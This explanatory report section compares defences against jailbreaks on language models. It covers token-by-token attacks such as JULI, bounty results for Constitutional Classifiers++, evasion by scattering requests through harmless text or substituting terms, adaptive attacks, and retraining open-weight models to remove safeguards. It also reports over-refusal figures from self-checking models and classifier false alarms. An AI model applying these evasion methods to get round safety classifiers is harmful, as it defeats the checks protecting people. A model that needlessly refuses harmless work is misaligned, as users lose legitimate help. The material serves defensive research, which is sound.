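In a token-by-token attack such as JULI, each call returns a single token, which looks harmless alone. To detect the attack, the classifier has to read the new token together with the text that the caller sends back as the start of the answer.

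### What the best-tested classifiers catch and miss

The most detailed evidence comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's own researchers tested classifiers that detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, such as a computer program, or by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones.

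The newer version reads the answer together with the prompt, so it can recognise a substitution that the prompt explains. Participants in a bounty programme tried to find jailbreaks that worked across eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of the eight questions.

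| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Prompt and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Checked together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The second row is weak evidence of improvement. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, but would produce two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The third row is stronger evidence, although the researchers had changed the questions and the bounties by then.

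Evading the classifiers also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

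The two-stage system runs all traffic through a classifier that needs little computation, then passes about 10% of that traffic to a more accurate one. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values at each token and converts it into a probability of harm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated those values. Averaging the probe's output over several neighbouring tokens during training keeps one odd token from raising a false alarm.

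This version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while the 2025 system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that is 500 interruptions instead of 3,800. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the bounty programme had found no such jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system either, and outside experts later found some with automated tools and considerable effort.

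The low error rate applies to one narrow subject. Anthropic warns that its classifier for cyberattacks can flag harmless security work. When a request is refused before any output, Anthropic charges the customer only if the refusal falls into one of three categories. These include biology, where it has measured few false alarms, but not cyberattacks. Developers can have the API send a declined request to another Claude model, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

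Simpler checks can perform much worse. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 check its own answers, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31 because it blocked many harmless answers. Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of self-check raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on Alpaca instructions from 2% to 33%. Moderation scores can also mislead, because a refusal that repeats the harmful request may be scored as harmful.

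### Which defences have faced attackers who adapt

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Most of the published tests don't address this.

| Defence | Tests against it | Did the attack adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Prefill, sampling settings, suppressed refusals, JULI | JULI did |
| Circuit Breakers | GCG, weak-to-strong, emulated disalignment, LINT, JULI | JULI did |
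| Gradient ascent | Four existing attacks | No |
| Deflection training | One forced opening with suppressed refusals | No |
| SafeDecoding | Six prompt attacks | No |
| Test-time safety alignment | Fixed sets of harmful prompts | No |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Bounty hunters over many hours | Yes |

JULI adapts automatically, because it trains its network on the target's own log probabilities. The bounty hunters adapted by trial and error, which is closer to how attackers behave against a real provider. But they attacked through prompts, so the results don't directly measure how well the classifiers work against a caller who also controls prefill or output formats.

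A visible refusal helps such attackers because it shows them that a particular approach failed. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it had first hidden some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." Anthropic then called hiding them the wrong tradeoff and made them visible. Charging for some refused requests is partly meant to make large-scale probing more expensive.

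### What is left when anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on defences in its parameters, which an attacker can change. When Zhao and colleagues retrained Llama-2-13B-Chat on harmful examples, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 1.3% to 93.7%. Training defences still stop people who know how to change a decoding setting but not how to retrain a model, though they do little against someone with the skill and hardware for retraining. A developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

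Developers can also filter the training data. If they remove detailed material on a subject such as dangerous pathogens before pretraining, the model may still comply with a harmful request but give little useful information. This should hold up better against attacks on decoding, which mostly rely on what the target model learned in training.

Success rates based on compliance would not show this benefit, because the filtered model might still comply. A fair test has to check whether its answers are correct and useful.

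Filtering training data can remove knowledge that doctors and researchers need, and it can't prevent harms that require only ordinary skills, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. An attacker could also put the filtered-out documents in the prompt or retrain the model on them, though that takes more work than forcing a token, and the attacker must find the documents first.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers is better able to block attacks than the model's developer, because it can run classifiers on every exchange, however the model was trained. This protects only the company's own service.
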